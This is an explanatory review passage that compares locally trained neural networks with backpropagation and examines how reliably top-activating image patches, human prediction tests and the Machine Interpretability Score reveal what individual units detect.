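Loverich (2026), in *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks*, adds labels to Hebbian learning and tests the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Every unit in the learned layers belongs to a class, such as "dog" or "cat", from the start. Within each class, competition keeps the units whose activities are largest in absolute value. A class's score is the average squared activity of those units, summed over the layers, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

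If the correct class scores highest by a large enough margin, the weights don't change. Otherwise, units of the correct class get a sign of +1, units of the highest-scoring wrong class get −1, and all others get 0. The rule multiplies this sign by the activities at the two ends of each connection. With activities of 2 and 3, the product is +6 for a unit of the correct class and −6 for a unit of the highest-scoring wrong class. An optimiser then combines the product with the running average of past products and uses only the sign of the result to set the step's direction.

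Learning now uses an error signal, because the signs depend on the label and on how well the network did. But the signs are the same for all units of a class, much like CLAPP's broadcast factor, and no layer receives errors through the weights of a later layer.

Because the method assigns each unit a class in advance, top patches would allow a more direct test than in most networks, where a researcher has to guess from the patches what a unit detects. We could count how many of a "dog" unit's top patches contain dogs and compare that with the count before training. We should expect little from the first layer, because its small filters can respond only to something like an edge or a colour, whatever their class.

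The search would also have to cover both the highest and lowest activations. Because the score squares each activity, −5 counts for more than +4. A figure with only the highest activations could leave out the images that contribute most to a unit's class.

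## Do local learning and backpropagation differ when features are measured?

Published figures rarely show locally trained units beside matching units from a backpropagation network. Several studies have instead compared the two kinds of network numerically, measuring how well a layer separates classes, how closely single units correspond, or how much a layer resembles human visual cortex. Most found differences, but some of these disappeared when the researcher fixed a bug or changed the analysis.

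### Wider layers help greedy training more

Mansur and Zylberberg trained networks with four or eight convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, using the Barlow Twins loss. The basic four-layer network has 32, 64, 128 and 256 channels. They multiplied these numbers by factors from 0.25 to 32, so the widest version has 8,192 channels in its last layer. At each width, they trained one copy of the network greedily and another end to end. They scored each copy with a nearest-neighbour probe, which assigns a test image the most common class among the training images with the most similar activations.

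In narrow networks, end-to-end training was more accurate. At 16 times the base width the two methods were almost level, and at 32 times greedy training was ahead in all three runs. (If the methods were equally good, greedy training would still win all three runs one time in eight.) The table shows how much the final accuracy rose when they widened the networks:

| Network | Greedy | End to end |
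|---|---|---|
| Four layers, 32 times wider | +14.8 points | +8.0 points |
| Eight layers, 16 times wider | +12.0 points | +0.1 points |

Part of this convergence comes from end-to-end networks getting worse late in training. In an example run at 32 times the base width, the end-to-end network peaked at 77.43% after 260 passes through the data and ended at 75.39%. The greedy network peaked at 78.29% after 920 passes and stayed near that level. Its lead was almost three points at the end of training, but its peak was less than one point higher. In the widest eight-layer networks, the end-to-end version still had the higher peak.

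At this width, the end-to-end network had a lower Barlow Twins loss than the greedy one but was less accurate, so past a certain point, getting better at the training task no longer helped to separate the classes. Gradually lowering the learning rate improved the wide end-to-end networks, but they remained less accurate than the greedy ones. With SimCLR, another contrastive loss, end-to-end training was still slightly more accurate even at the greatest width. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, greedy training was again more accurate in the widest networks. The SimCLR and CIFAR-100 results each come from a single run.

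### Two measures of how classes are arranged

To find out why the wide greedy networks did so well, Mansur and Zylberberg measured two properties of the last layer's activations. The first, signal–signal factorisation, measures how evenly the differences between classes are spread over independent directions. If every class has the same number of images, it is proportional to

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

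where each λ is the variance of the class averages along one direction. Variances of 4, 4 and 4 give 144/48 = 3, so all three directions count fully. Variances of 10, 1 and 1 have the same total but give only 1.4, because one direction dominates.

The second measure, signal–noise factorisation, compares the differences between classes with the variation within each class along the same directions. If dogs and cats differ along one direction, variation among dogs lowers the score only if it is also along that direction. In theory, a classifier generalises to new images more easily when both measures are higher.

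At 32 times the base width, the greedy network scored higher on both measures. The end-to-end network's scores peaked after 160 and 220 passes, and its score on the first measure then fell steadily. That decline doesn't explain the whole difference, because the greedy network's scores rose with each added layer and ended above those peaks. The first measure can't explain the accuracies by itself, because at 8 times the base width greedy networks already scored higher on it than end-to-end networks but were less accurate.

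We can't tell from either measure whether the units differ. Both measures stay the same when a rotation mixes the units together. In Bau and colleagues' test, such a rotation removed 80% of the distinct concepts. Two layers could therefore have identical geometry but very different top patches.

### Pairing units across networks

The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary, so unit 17 in one network has no special relation to unit 17 in another. To compare individual units across networks, we first have to pair them up.

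*Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* (Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards, 2017) did this for a local rule inspired by the shape of cortical neurons. Its network for handwritten digits has 500 hidden neurons, each with one compartment for input from the image and another for feedback from the output layer. Training alternates between a phase with only the image and a phase in which the output layer also receives the correct answer. The feedback gives each hidden neuron its own error signal and travels through random weights, so the method avoids weight transport.

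Each hidden neuron's weights form an image, called its receptive field. For every receptive field that the local rule produced, Guerguiev and colleagues found the most strongly correlated one in a network trained by backpropagation. This is an early numerical version of comparing receptive fields by eye.

However, the best of many candidates will look fairly good by chance. If a receptive field consisted of 784 independent pixels, the best match among 500 unrelated fields would have a correlation of about 0.1. But neighbouring pixels tend to have similar weights. If this leaves the equivalent of only 50 independent values, the best chance correlation rises to about 0.4. Shuffling the pixels would destroy this smoothness and underestimate the chance correlation.

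We also need to know how well two backpropagation networks match each other. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) trained four networks based on AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights. All four reached between 58.6% and 58.9% accuracy on ImageNet. The study matched each unit in one network to the unit in the same layer of another whose activations correlated most strongly with its own across the validation images. This method works at any depth because it compares activations instead of weights.

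In the first layer, the best matches had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. For pairs from both ends of this range, Li and colleagues showed the single patch that activated each unit most strongly. These patches were nearly identical in the best pairs and had little in common in the worst. On average, units matched best in the first layer and worst in the fourth. So even two networks trained with the same data, objective and update rule each have units with no counterpart in the other. If a locally trained network lacks one of a backpropagation network's units, the random start could be the reason.

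The rules for pairing matter too. If one network has six units for faces and another has five, one-to-one pairing leaves the sixth face unit with an unrelated partner. Reusing partners avoids this but hides the difference in the number of face units.

Other measures give quite different numbers. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) compares groups of units by a stricter standard and reports very low similarity in most convolutional layers of networks that differed only in their random start. A low score between a locally trained network and a backpropagation network is therefore hard to interpret without a score from the same measure for two backpropagation networks. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) extends one-to-one pairing to layers of different sizes and tests how the match changes as one network's units are gradually mixed together. This measure suits top patches because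 they also depend on the individual units.

### Comparing learning rules with the human brain

Another approach is to compare every network with the same brain recordings. Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, trained one small architecture with three convolutional layers using four rules: backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding and spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), which changes a weight according to the order in which two neurons fire. Each rule had five random starts, and an untrained copy served as the control.

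The main comparison covers 210,205 pairs of photographs. For each pair, Leutenegger calculated how differently a network's first layer responded to the two photographs, and how differently the primary visual cortex (V1) responded in brain scans of three people. A network scores well if the pairs that produce similar responses in its first layer also produce similar responses in V1.

The untrained network scored 0.053 and the backpropagation network 0.022. In *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026), Leutenegger then followed the scores through training. After one pass through the data, the backpropagation network seemed to have lost 90% of its match with V1. The networks trained with local rules seemed to have lost less, 25% for predictive coding and 31% for STDP.

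A correction in August 2026 withdrew this claim. The networks use batch normalisation. During testing, the backpropagation networks rescaled activations with means and variances stored from training, but a bug made the predictive coding and STDP networks recalculate these values for each batch of test images. With the bug fixed, predictive coding lost more of its match with V1 than backpropagation did (0.040 against 0.031). The same bug could spoil a search for top patches, because a unit's activation on one image would depend on which other images were in the batch.

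The predictive coding network had another problem. Leutenegger (2026), in *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex*, measured how far the filters had moved from their random starting values, as a share of their original size:

| Layer | Backpropagation | Predictive coding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 90.4% | 7.2% |
| 3 | 119.2% | 0.0% |

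The third-layer filters never changed, so top patches for those units would be labeled "predictive coding" but show what random filters respond to. The network's accuracy of 56.7% can't be used to detect this, because backpropagation trained the fully connected layers that read out the features. The untrained control, at 10.0%, also had untrained readout layers, so random filters with a trained readout would have been a fairer control for accuracy.

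Leutenegger also printed 16 first-layer filters for each rule. All five sets show patches of contrasting colour instead of stripes. A numerical score for stripes averaged 1.99 for backpropagation and 1.73 for the untrained network, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 for each. Neither these pictures nor this score separates the rules, although backpropagation had changed its filters by almost a third.

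### When the analysis decides the winner

The untrained network's advantage was fragile too, because it depended on image size. The trained networks had learned from images 32 pixels wide, but the V1 comparison used images 224 pixels wide. When Leutenegger tested them at 32 pixels, the untrained and backpropagation networks scored the same. A 3 × 3 filter covers about 9% of the width of the small image but only 1.3% of the large one. A search for top patches in enlarged photographs would likewise show how a unit responds to details at a scale absent from its training images.

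Even this effect of image size depends on how we normalise the responses. Suppose three units have average activations of 10, 5 and 0, and one image gives (11, 4, 0) while another gives (9, 6, 0). The correlation between these two lists is 0.94, so the images seem almost identical, but that correlation mostly reflects the units' averages, which are the same for every image. If we first subtract each unit's average, the lists become (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), and the correlation is −1.

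Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, therefore repeated the comparison in 28 ways. The untrained network was clearly ahead in 5, the backpropagation network was clearly ahead in 9, and the other 14 were inconclusive. In a second set of recordings, from eight people, none of the 28 analyses favoured the untrained network under that dataset's standard normalisation.

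Leutenegger also fitted a linear model that predicts the response at each point in V1 from the first layer's activations. In the original recordings, backpropagation gave better predictions than the untrained network and all three other rules in every one of the five random starts. This reverses the original account of local learning, but the scores were low. With the feature maps averaged over a 4 × 4 grid, the typical correlation for backpropagation was 0.086, while local brightness and contrast alone reached 0.106. Because these simple image measures predicted the responses better than every network, the comparison gives little evidence about which rule learns more brain-like features.

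The evidence that training raises scores is somewhat stronger in the lateral occipital complex, an area that responds to objects. There, the backpropagation network scored higher than the untrained one under every normalisation and distance measure tested, although many of these differences were too uncertain to be evidence on their own. Leutenegger found no clear differences in this area between networks trained with different learning rules.

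### Lengthening the error's path

In the Forward-Forward algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, each layer learns to respond strongly to positive examples, such as an image with its correct label, and weakly to negative ones, such as an image with a wrong label. No error passes between layers. In *The Price of Locality*, Wu, Liu and Chen (2026) asked why the algorithm performs worse than backpropagation, especially in deep networks.

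Wu and colleagues identify two problems with Forward-Forward training. First, all the layers learn at once, so each has to adapt to inputs that keep changing. Second, the error signals lack variety. Each layer's signal indicates only whether its overall response should be stronger or weaker, whereas backpropagation sends different errors to every layer when two images need different corrections at the output. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that this lack of variety can lead deep layers to represent all images in nearly the same way.

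One experiment varied how far the error could travel by dividing a 12-layer network into blocks. The error could pass freely within each block but not between blocks. Effective rank, calculated with the same formula as in the three-variance example above, measured the variety of the error signals.

| Training | Best accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Effective rank of error signals |
|---|---|---|
| 12 blocks of 1 layer | 53.0% | 2.2 |
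| 6 blocks of 2 layers | 58.1% | 5.1 |
| 4 blocks of 3 layers | 67.6% | 4.9 |
| 3 blocks of 4 layers | 72.2% | 5.1 |
| 2 blocks of 6 layers | 76.2% | 7.6 |
| 1 block of 12 layers | 78.7% | 8.0 |
| Ordinary backpropagation | 85.7% | 31.7 |

This design separates how far the error travels from the choice of objective, two things that usually change together. In the last two rows, the error travels through the whole network, but the objective differs. Extending the error's path raised accuracy by about 26 points, and switching to the ordinary objective added another 7. The variety of the error signals can't be the only cause of the differences in accuracy, because accuracy rose by 14 points between the second and fourth rows while the effective rank barely changed.

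Wu and colleagues did not publish top patches for these networks, but the series would be ideal for testing how useful such patches are. Top patches might well miss the kind of collapse the theory predicts, because they depend only on the ranking of activations. Suppose one unit gives 5 for grass and 0 for everything else, while another gives 5.01 for grass and 5.00 for everything else. The top patches for both units would all show grass, even though the second unit hardly distinguishes grass from anything else.

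The path the error signal takes through a network may also affect which layer a feature appears in. *End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck through Layer-Role Differentiation* (2024) uses a measure of statistical dependence to compare end-to-end and layer-wise training, and links the advantage of end-to-end training to layers taking on different roles. If so, pairing units from two networks only within the same layer could miss a counterpart at another depth.

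### How much of its input a layer keeps

A common worry about local learning is that an early layer will discard information that a later layer needs. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) offer a way to measure this loss of information in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, although they tested no locally trained networks. They run the small patches that a layer's filters cover through the layer, then train a linear decoder to reconstruct each patch from the output. The score is the share of the patches' variance that the decoder recovers.

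They compared trained filters with random filters in 13 networks. In 10 of them, the trained filters kept less of the input on average over layers. The differences were mostly small, ranging from −0.10 in AlexNet to +0.04 in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. Recoverability usually fell with depth, but in the networks trained on CIFAR, it followed almost the same curve with random filters. A similar decline in a locally trained network would therefore not show that the local rule had discarded information.

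A small net difference can also result from larger effects that cancel out. In ResNet-50, training changed average recoverability by only −0.003. But Spiridonov and colleagues found that giving random filters the directions of the trained ones raised recoverability by 0.035, while copying how often the trained units were active lowered it by 0.022.

Their control, which randomises only the layer being studied and leaves the trained layers below it intact, would also be useful for top patches. If a fifth-layer unit's top patches still show dog faces after we randomise its filter, its preference for dog faces comes mostly from the layers below. We couldn't learn this from a fully untrained network, because all of its layers are random.

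### How to compare patches soundly

A sound comparison between a local rule and backpropagation would combine the strengths of these studies:

1. **Match the networks.** Use the same architecture, normalisation, activation function and training images, and the same loss if the rule allows it. Tune both methods with equal care, and save each network at several points in case one gets worse late in training.
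2. **Train several copies.** Use at least five random starts per method. If the local networks come out ahead in all five, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 32, compared with 1 in 8 for three.
3. **Include untrained controls.** Use one fully untrained copy, and one trained copy with only the layer of interest randomised. Also check how far each layer's filters moved during training.
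4. **Run the same search.** Use the same held-out images for every network, at the size used in training. Fix the score, the number of patches and the way of cropping them in advance.
5. **Draw units at random.** To have a good chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 60% of units with a clear theme, we need roughly 95 units per method. Report dead units instead of quietly replacing them.
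6. **Hide the labels.** Have people judge shuffled, unlabelled rows from all the networks, including the untrained ones.
7. **Match units by their activations.** Find each unit's best partner on one half of the images, then measure the correlation on the other half, so that lucky matches don't inflate the result.

The last step also needs pairs of networks trained by the same method. For example, the average correlations might be:

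| Networks compared | Average correlation of best matches |
|---|---|
| Two trained by backpropagation | 0.60 |
| Two trained by the local rule | 0.58 |
| One of each | 0.45 |
| Backpropagation and untrained | 0.30 |

These invented numbers would be good evidence that the two methods produce different units, because networks match less well across methods than within either one. If the third number were 0.59, changing the method would make no more difference than changing the random start. A figure could then show the top patches of randomly chosen pairs side by side, with the correlation next to each pair. Readers would see units that there is a reason to compare, and could judge how typical each resemblance is.

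## Can people predict a unit's responses from its top patches?

Even a careful comparison of two networks ends with someone looking at rows of top patches, so it matters how much a viewer can learn from them. Researchers at the University of Tübingen tested this with a task that has right and wrong answers. They showed people images that strongly excite a unit, then asked them to predict its response to new images.

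### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed each participant nine reference images that strongly excite a unit and nine that excite it least. The participant had to pick which of two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's range, excites the unit more. For example, if the strong references all contain stripes and the weak ones show clear skies, a zebra is a better choice than a lake. Guessing gives the right answer 50% of the time.

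In the first experiment, ten people who knew about convolutional networks did this for 45 units from nine layers of Inception V1, a network trained on ImageNet. The synthetic references came from the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert.

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 92% ± 2 |
| Synthetic images | 82% ± 4 |
| None | Close to 50% |

The margins are two standard errors. If people either know the answer or guess, 92% correct means they knew it in 84% of trials and guessed right in another 8%. By the same calculation, they knew it in 64% of trials with synthetic images. Participants were also more confident with photographs and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average.

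Borowski and colleagues intended the photographs only as a baseline. The synthetic images activated the units about ten times as strongly but were less informative than the photographs, so an image that activates a unit more strongly is not necessarily a better guide to how that unit responds to photographs.

A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 units, varied the number of references:

| Reference images | Photographs | Synthetic images |
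|---|---|---|
| One strong image | 73% | 64% |
| Nine strong and nine weak images | 91% | 72% |

People shown a single photograph answered correctly less than half the time. Images that activate a unit weakly also seem to matter, and three participants said they had relied on them. Figures of top patches usually omit these images, so readers have less information than the participants who scored over 90%.

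Thirteen of the 23 people had no expertise and heard only that a computer program had "favourite images", yet they did about as well as the experts. Scores were only slightly higher for units hand-picked because they looked interpretable than for random ones, and Borowski and colleagues conclude that hand-picking has little effect. The evidence for this is weak, because only nine of the units were hand-picked and the average score of 92% left little room for higher scores on them.

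The test was also deliberately easy. The stronger of the two new photographs always ranked between 91st and 110th among 50,000, in the top 0.3%. The participants saw whole photographs, ranked by the unit's average activation over all positions, whereas a figure of top patches shows crops, usually chosen by maximum activation. Cropping could help by removing irrelevant scenery or hurt by removing context. Borowski and colleagues add that their results do not show how helpful such images are for "comparing different CNNs", which readers need to do when they look at a figure about a new learning rule.

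### Which part of the photograph matters?

People can pass this test with a wrong idea of what the unit detects. Suppose a unit responds to grass, and its top images all show sheep on grass. Someone who thinks it detects sheep will still correctly choose a new photograph of sheep on grass over one of a car.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues designed a test that could expose this mistake. They took a photograph that strongly excites a unit and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy, and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that excites the unit more. In the sheep example, someone who thought the unit detected sheep would wrongly choose the copy with the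 sheep visible and the grass covered.

The experiment used 18 units from Inception V1, with 50 online workers for each kind of reference. "Mixed" references consisted of five photographs and four synthetic images. "Blurred" references were photographs blurred everywhere except the most important square.

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic | 67% |
| Photographs, mixed or blurred | 66–67% |

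All the references helped a little, and none helped significantly more than the others. This undercuts the main argument for synthetic images, which is that they isolate the cause of a response. The result is also disappointing for top patches, because the blurred references did no better than whole photographs. Blurring directs attention to one part of each photograph, which makes these references the closest of the set to cropped patches.

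Simple strategies that used no references did nearly as well. Always choosing the copy with the more visible main object scored 63%, as did always choosing the copy whose covered area had less contrast. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the low scores, because the two lead researchers also took the test and scored only one to six points higher than the workers.

Some of the difficulty came from the test. A square of fixed size may not cover the relevant part neatly, and people did better when the two copies differed more in activation. But the people without references judged the same squares, so the gain of six or seven points is still a fair measure of what the references added. Scores also varied widely between units. People did well on one that seems to respond to yellow and black, but scored close to chance or just above it on most.

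### Better synthetic images, but only for output units

Fel and colleagues used a similar test to check whether their method, MACO, makes more helpful synthetic images than the older one. They analysed the answers of 174 people, each of whom saw either four synthetic images per unit, made by MACO or the older method, or no reference images. The units came from VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer.

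They report the results as differences in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones:

| Comparison | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|
| MACO against no references | 0.92 |
| MACO against the older method | 0.66 |
| MACO with unimportant areas faded out, against no references | 0.69 |
| MACO with unimportant areas faded out, against the older method | 0.43 |

A difference of 0.92 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5. Someone who would be right 60% of the time without references would be right about 79% of the time with MACO. The older method was not significantly better than no references.

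These gains are much larger than those in the 2021 study, but the units were all output units, which stand for classes such as peacock, broccoli or cowboy boot. A participant who recognised a peacock in the synthetic images could choose the copy with the peacock visible. For a hidden unit, there may be no familiar object to recognise.

Fel and colleagues also placed the covered squares differently. In a pilot that used the 2021 study's placement, people without references were right 83% of the time, because one square often covered only background. The researchers therefore moved that square to another object or another part of the same object. They did not test photographs as references, so their study shows that MACO improves on older synthetic images but does not show whether it improves on top patches.

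### Do better networks have more predictable units?

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) returned to the test with two different photographs and gave it to online workers for nine networks. The networks ranged in size from Inception V1, also called GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million images and others from 400 million. For each network, the researchers drew 84 units at random and collected answers from 30 people per unit.

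With photographs as references, people scored about 80% for every network, although the networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%. Most differences between networks were not significant, and people scored lower for the two newest designs than for GoogLeNet. Photographs again helped people more than synthetic images did in every network tested with both.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar pattern in newer models, whose task performance did not predict how interpretable their features were to people. DINOv2 and SigLIP matched CLIP's ImageNet accuracy but scored about eight points lower on one measure of interpretability.

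This makes the test a poor way to detect differences in training. If networks that differ so much in size, data and accuracy all score about 80%, a locally trained network could also score 80% despite having learned something quite different. The score measures how predictable a network's units are, not what they respond to, so dog-face units in one network and car-wheel units in another could both score 90%.

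### Extreme responses and the other 99%

At first, the new photographs in the choice test came from the extreme ends of each unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues then repeated the test for two of the networks with the same references but less extreme new photographs, from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations and the matching points at the low end.

Scores fell sharply even at the 99th percentile. With synthetic references, they were close to chance. Units that were easy to predict at the extremes were not reliably easy to predict at less extreme activations, so a high score on the original test is weak evidence that people understand the unit in general.

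In 15 units from GoogLeNet, Zimmermann and colleagues found that the number of images declines smoothly as activation rises, with no separate peak for the strongest images. Such a peak would have suggested that the strongest images form a separate group, to which the unit responds for different reasons. The references would then not help people predict the unit's responses to images outside that group.

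A smooth decline doesn't fully answer the objection, because even a perfect description of a unit's top images can stop applying further down the ranking. ImageNet's training set has about 1.3 million photographs, or 1,300 per class, so a photograph at the 99th percentile ranks about 13,000th. If a unit detects peacocks, the peacock photographs will all rank well above that. Its response to the 13,000th photograph may depend on a weaker cue, such as a patch of blue-green. A viewer who had correctly concluded "peacocks" from the references would then have to guess.

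People may therefore have read the top images correctly and still scored low on the harder test. Their low scores show that what they learned from those images barely extends to the rest of the unit's range of activations. This is a serious limitation if we want to know what the unit contributes to the network, because later layers receive its moderate activations as well as its strongest ones.

Testing the whole range with people is expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which evaluates descriptions of what neurons respond to, cuts the cost about 30-fold with importance sampling. This method shows raters the most informative images more often, then corrects the average for the uneven sampling.

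### A score that needs no human observers

Having people test all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with a program that compares images. The program produces the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS), which some later work calls the Mechanistic Interpretability Score.

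The program uses DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images look, which its makers trained to match human judgements. Let E⁺ be the nine strong references, E⁻ the nine weak ones, and s(q, E) the average similarity between a new photograph q and the images in E. For a strongly activating photograph q⁺ and a weakly activating one q⁻, the program calculates

D = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]

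D is large if each photograph looks more like the references from its own end of the range. For example, the average similarities might be:

| | To strong references | To weak references | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong photograph | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Weak photograph | 0.28 | 0.38 | −0.10 |

Here D is 0.20 − (−0.10) = 0.30. The program converts D into a probability of choosing correctly,

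p = 1 / (1 + exp(−αD))

and averages p over 20 such tasks to get the unit's score. The constant α sets how confident the program is. Zimmermann and colleagues fitted it to a small share of the human results and give it as 0.16. However, similarities lie between −1 and 1, so D can't exceed 4, and multiplying it by 0.16 would cap the score at about 0.65. Since the scores they report are mostly well above that, they presumably divide by 0.16 instead. In the example, this gives p = 0.87.

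The score matches the human results well. Across individual units, its correlation with people's scores was 0.80, close to the maximum of 0.82 that the noise in the human data allows. To check its predictions, Zimmermann and colleagues picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring untested units in each of two networks and tested 236 people on them. The high-scoring units had an average MIS of 0.99 and the low-scoring ones about 0.6, and people's scores were close to these averages.

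### What the score shows across 835 networks

Because the score takes little computation, Zimmermann and colleagues could calculate it for more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. More accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. The human study of nine networks had found no such relation for photographs, perhaps because nine networks were too few to show it.

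Wider layers tended to have higher scores. Hebbian networks such as SoftHebb have very wide later layers, so if one scored higher than a narrower network trained by backpropagation, its width might be the reason.

The most useful result for judging figures of top patches is that a ResNet-50's average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the images, then fell for the rest of training while the network became more accurate. The score was above chance before training, apparently because many of the untrained units responded to colour, and the later layers accounted for most of the early rise. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as ones for colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder for people to recognise.

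So even a network that has barely begun to learn can have top images with an obvious common theme. We don't know whether Hebbian networks follow the same curve. But Journé and colleagues trained theirs on a single pass through the images, so a fully trained backpropagation network might look less tidy in comparison just because it was trained for longer.

The score also has the same limitation as the original test, since it normally uses photographs from the extremes of a unit's responses. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents another score, which is highest for neurons that fire for images of the same thing, such as close-ups of koalas. This score agreed well with 71 people's answers to 1,000 questions. But the paper illustrates it with the 16 images that activate each neuron most strongly, which have the same limitation.

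### How researchers use the score in 2026

Zhou and Klindt (2026) use the MIS in *Complete or Sparse* as a proxy for whether a unit represents a single underlying property of the data, which they can't observe directly. Their theory predicts that units that do should have counterparts in other networks trained on similar data. To look for these, they matched units by how strongly their activations correlate, much as Li and colleagues did.

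Units with a higher MIS had closer counterparts in all 12 comparisons among four vision networks. The relation was weaker in language models. Between neurons in the visual cortex of two macaques, the correlations were only 0.16 and 0.14, and neither was statistically significant.

If the pattern in vision networks also holds between training methods, the units that two networks share are most likely to be the readable ones. Choosing readable units for a figure would then make the networks look more alike than they are. The units that differ would more often have confusing patches, which authors are most tempted to leave out.

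### The missing test of local learning

None of the studies described here tested a locally trained network, but the human test would be feasible. When Zimmermann and colleagues planned their study of nine networks, they calculated that they would need about 86 units per network and 30 answers per unit to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, which they considered large enough to matter. They settled on 84 units, which required 63 participants for each network and kind of reference. Comparing CLAPP with end-to-end CPC would therefore require about 126 people, and an untrained control would require another 63.

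The MIS would take even less work, as it needs only the network's activations. But it was validated on nine networks trained by backpropagation, using ordinary ImageNet photographs. CLAPP's encoder processes grey tiles 16 pixels wide, and DreamSim's similarity scores for such tiny images may not match people's judgments. Researchers would first have to check the MIS against human answers for a sample of CLAPP's units.

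## When do top patches misrepresent a unit, and what can correct them?

Top patches can misrepresent a unit because they show only the inputs that activate it most strongly. Patches that activate it less may look quite different, so a viewer can correctly identify what the top patches have in common and still be wrong about the unit.

### Nine dogs and 2,500 wheels

Suppose a unit outputs 10 for dog faces, 6 for wheels and 0 for everything else. In a search set of 50,000 images, 0.1% show a dog's face and 5% show a wheel:

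| Content | Images | Activation | Total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog face | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| Wheel | 2,500 | 6 | 15,000 |

The top nine patches all show dogs, although 98% of the images that excite the unit show wheels. Showing more patches helps only if there are at least 51.

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a real unit like this in the last block of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. It responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals.

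They also measured how much of a unit's effect on the network comes from its top images. They set each unit's activation to zero and recorded how much this changed the network's accuracy and loss on each of 50,000 validation images. They then ranked the images by the unit's average activation and added up the sizes of the changes:

| Images included | First layer | Last block | All units |
|---|---|---|---|
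| Top 15 | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 12% | 39% | 31% |
| Top half | 55% | 85% | 77% |

The top 15 images make up 0.03% of the set. Each contributes about nine times as much to the unit's effect as an average image, but a figure that shows all 15 still leaves out more than 99.7% of that effect.

Showing images from the whole range of activations can correct this, but a random sample can miss rare images. In the example, nine images drawn at random from the 2,550 that excite the unit have an 84% chance of including no dogs. The figure would then omit the dogs instead of the wheels. It is better to divide the range into bands, show a few images from each, and print the number of images in each band. With bands of 8 to 10, 4 to 8 and below 4, the reader would see dogs, wheels and images that do not excite the unit, labelled with the counts 50, 2,500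 and 47,450.

Oikarinen and Weng instead describe each unit as a weighted sum of concepts, fitted to its activations over the whole range. For the unit in the example, the description would be

predicted activation = 10 · P(dog face) + 6 · P(wheel)

where P is the probability that the image contains the concept. To test a description, they use a separate model of images and text to estimate the probabilities for new images, then correlate the predicted activations with the real ones. If no image contains both a dog and a wheel, the label "dog face" alone would have a correlation of only 0.23, "wheel" alone would have 0.97, and the sum would have 1. A label based on the top nine patches would therefore do badly on this test. On a second score, which replaces the unit's real activations with the predicted ones, their descriptions did more than three times as well as earlier methods.

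Top patches also don't show what activates a unit least. *Letting the neural code speak* cites evidence that particular features suppress many neurons in the visual cortex below their resting activity. It therefore looks for the photographs that activate each neuron least as well as most, after scaling all the photographs to the same norm within the neuron's receptive field. For a convolutional unit, the least activating patches would have to be ranked by the unit's values before ReLU.

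### A butterfly detector that misses most butterflies

Zhou and colleagues relied on each unit's top 60 images when they reported that object detectors emerge in a network trained on scenes. In *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale and colleagues recorded the activations of AlexNet units on the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly, to check how such units respond to images outside the top set.

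For one unit in a fully connected layer, 59 of the top 60 photographs showed Monarch butterflies, a precision of 98%, well above the 75% that Zhou and colleagues required. But the set contained 1,241 Monarch photographs, so the top 60 included only about 5% of them. The unit's activation was zero for 72 of the other Monarch photographs.

A lower threshold includes more Monarch butterflies but also more other images. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold with the largest difference between the hit rate (the share of Monarchs above it) and the false-alarm rate (the share of other images above it). The largest difference was 0.82, but they report that over 99% of the images above that threshold were not Monarchs.

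This figure makes the unit look worse than it is, because only one photograph in 581 shows a Monarch. If 92% of Monarchs and 10% of other images exceeded the threshold, the difference between the two rates would be 0.82, but the images above the threshold would still include about 63 other images for every Monarch. The unit is much more likely to respond strongly to a Monarch than to another image, but a strong response is poor evidence that the image shows one.

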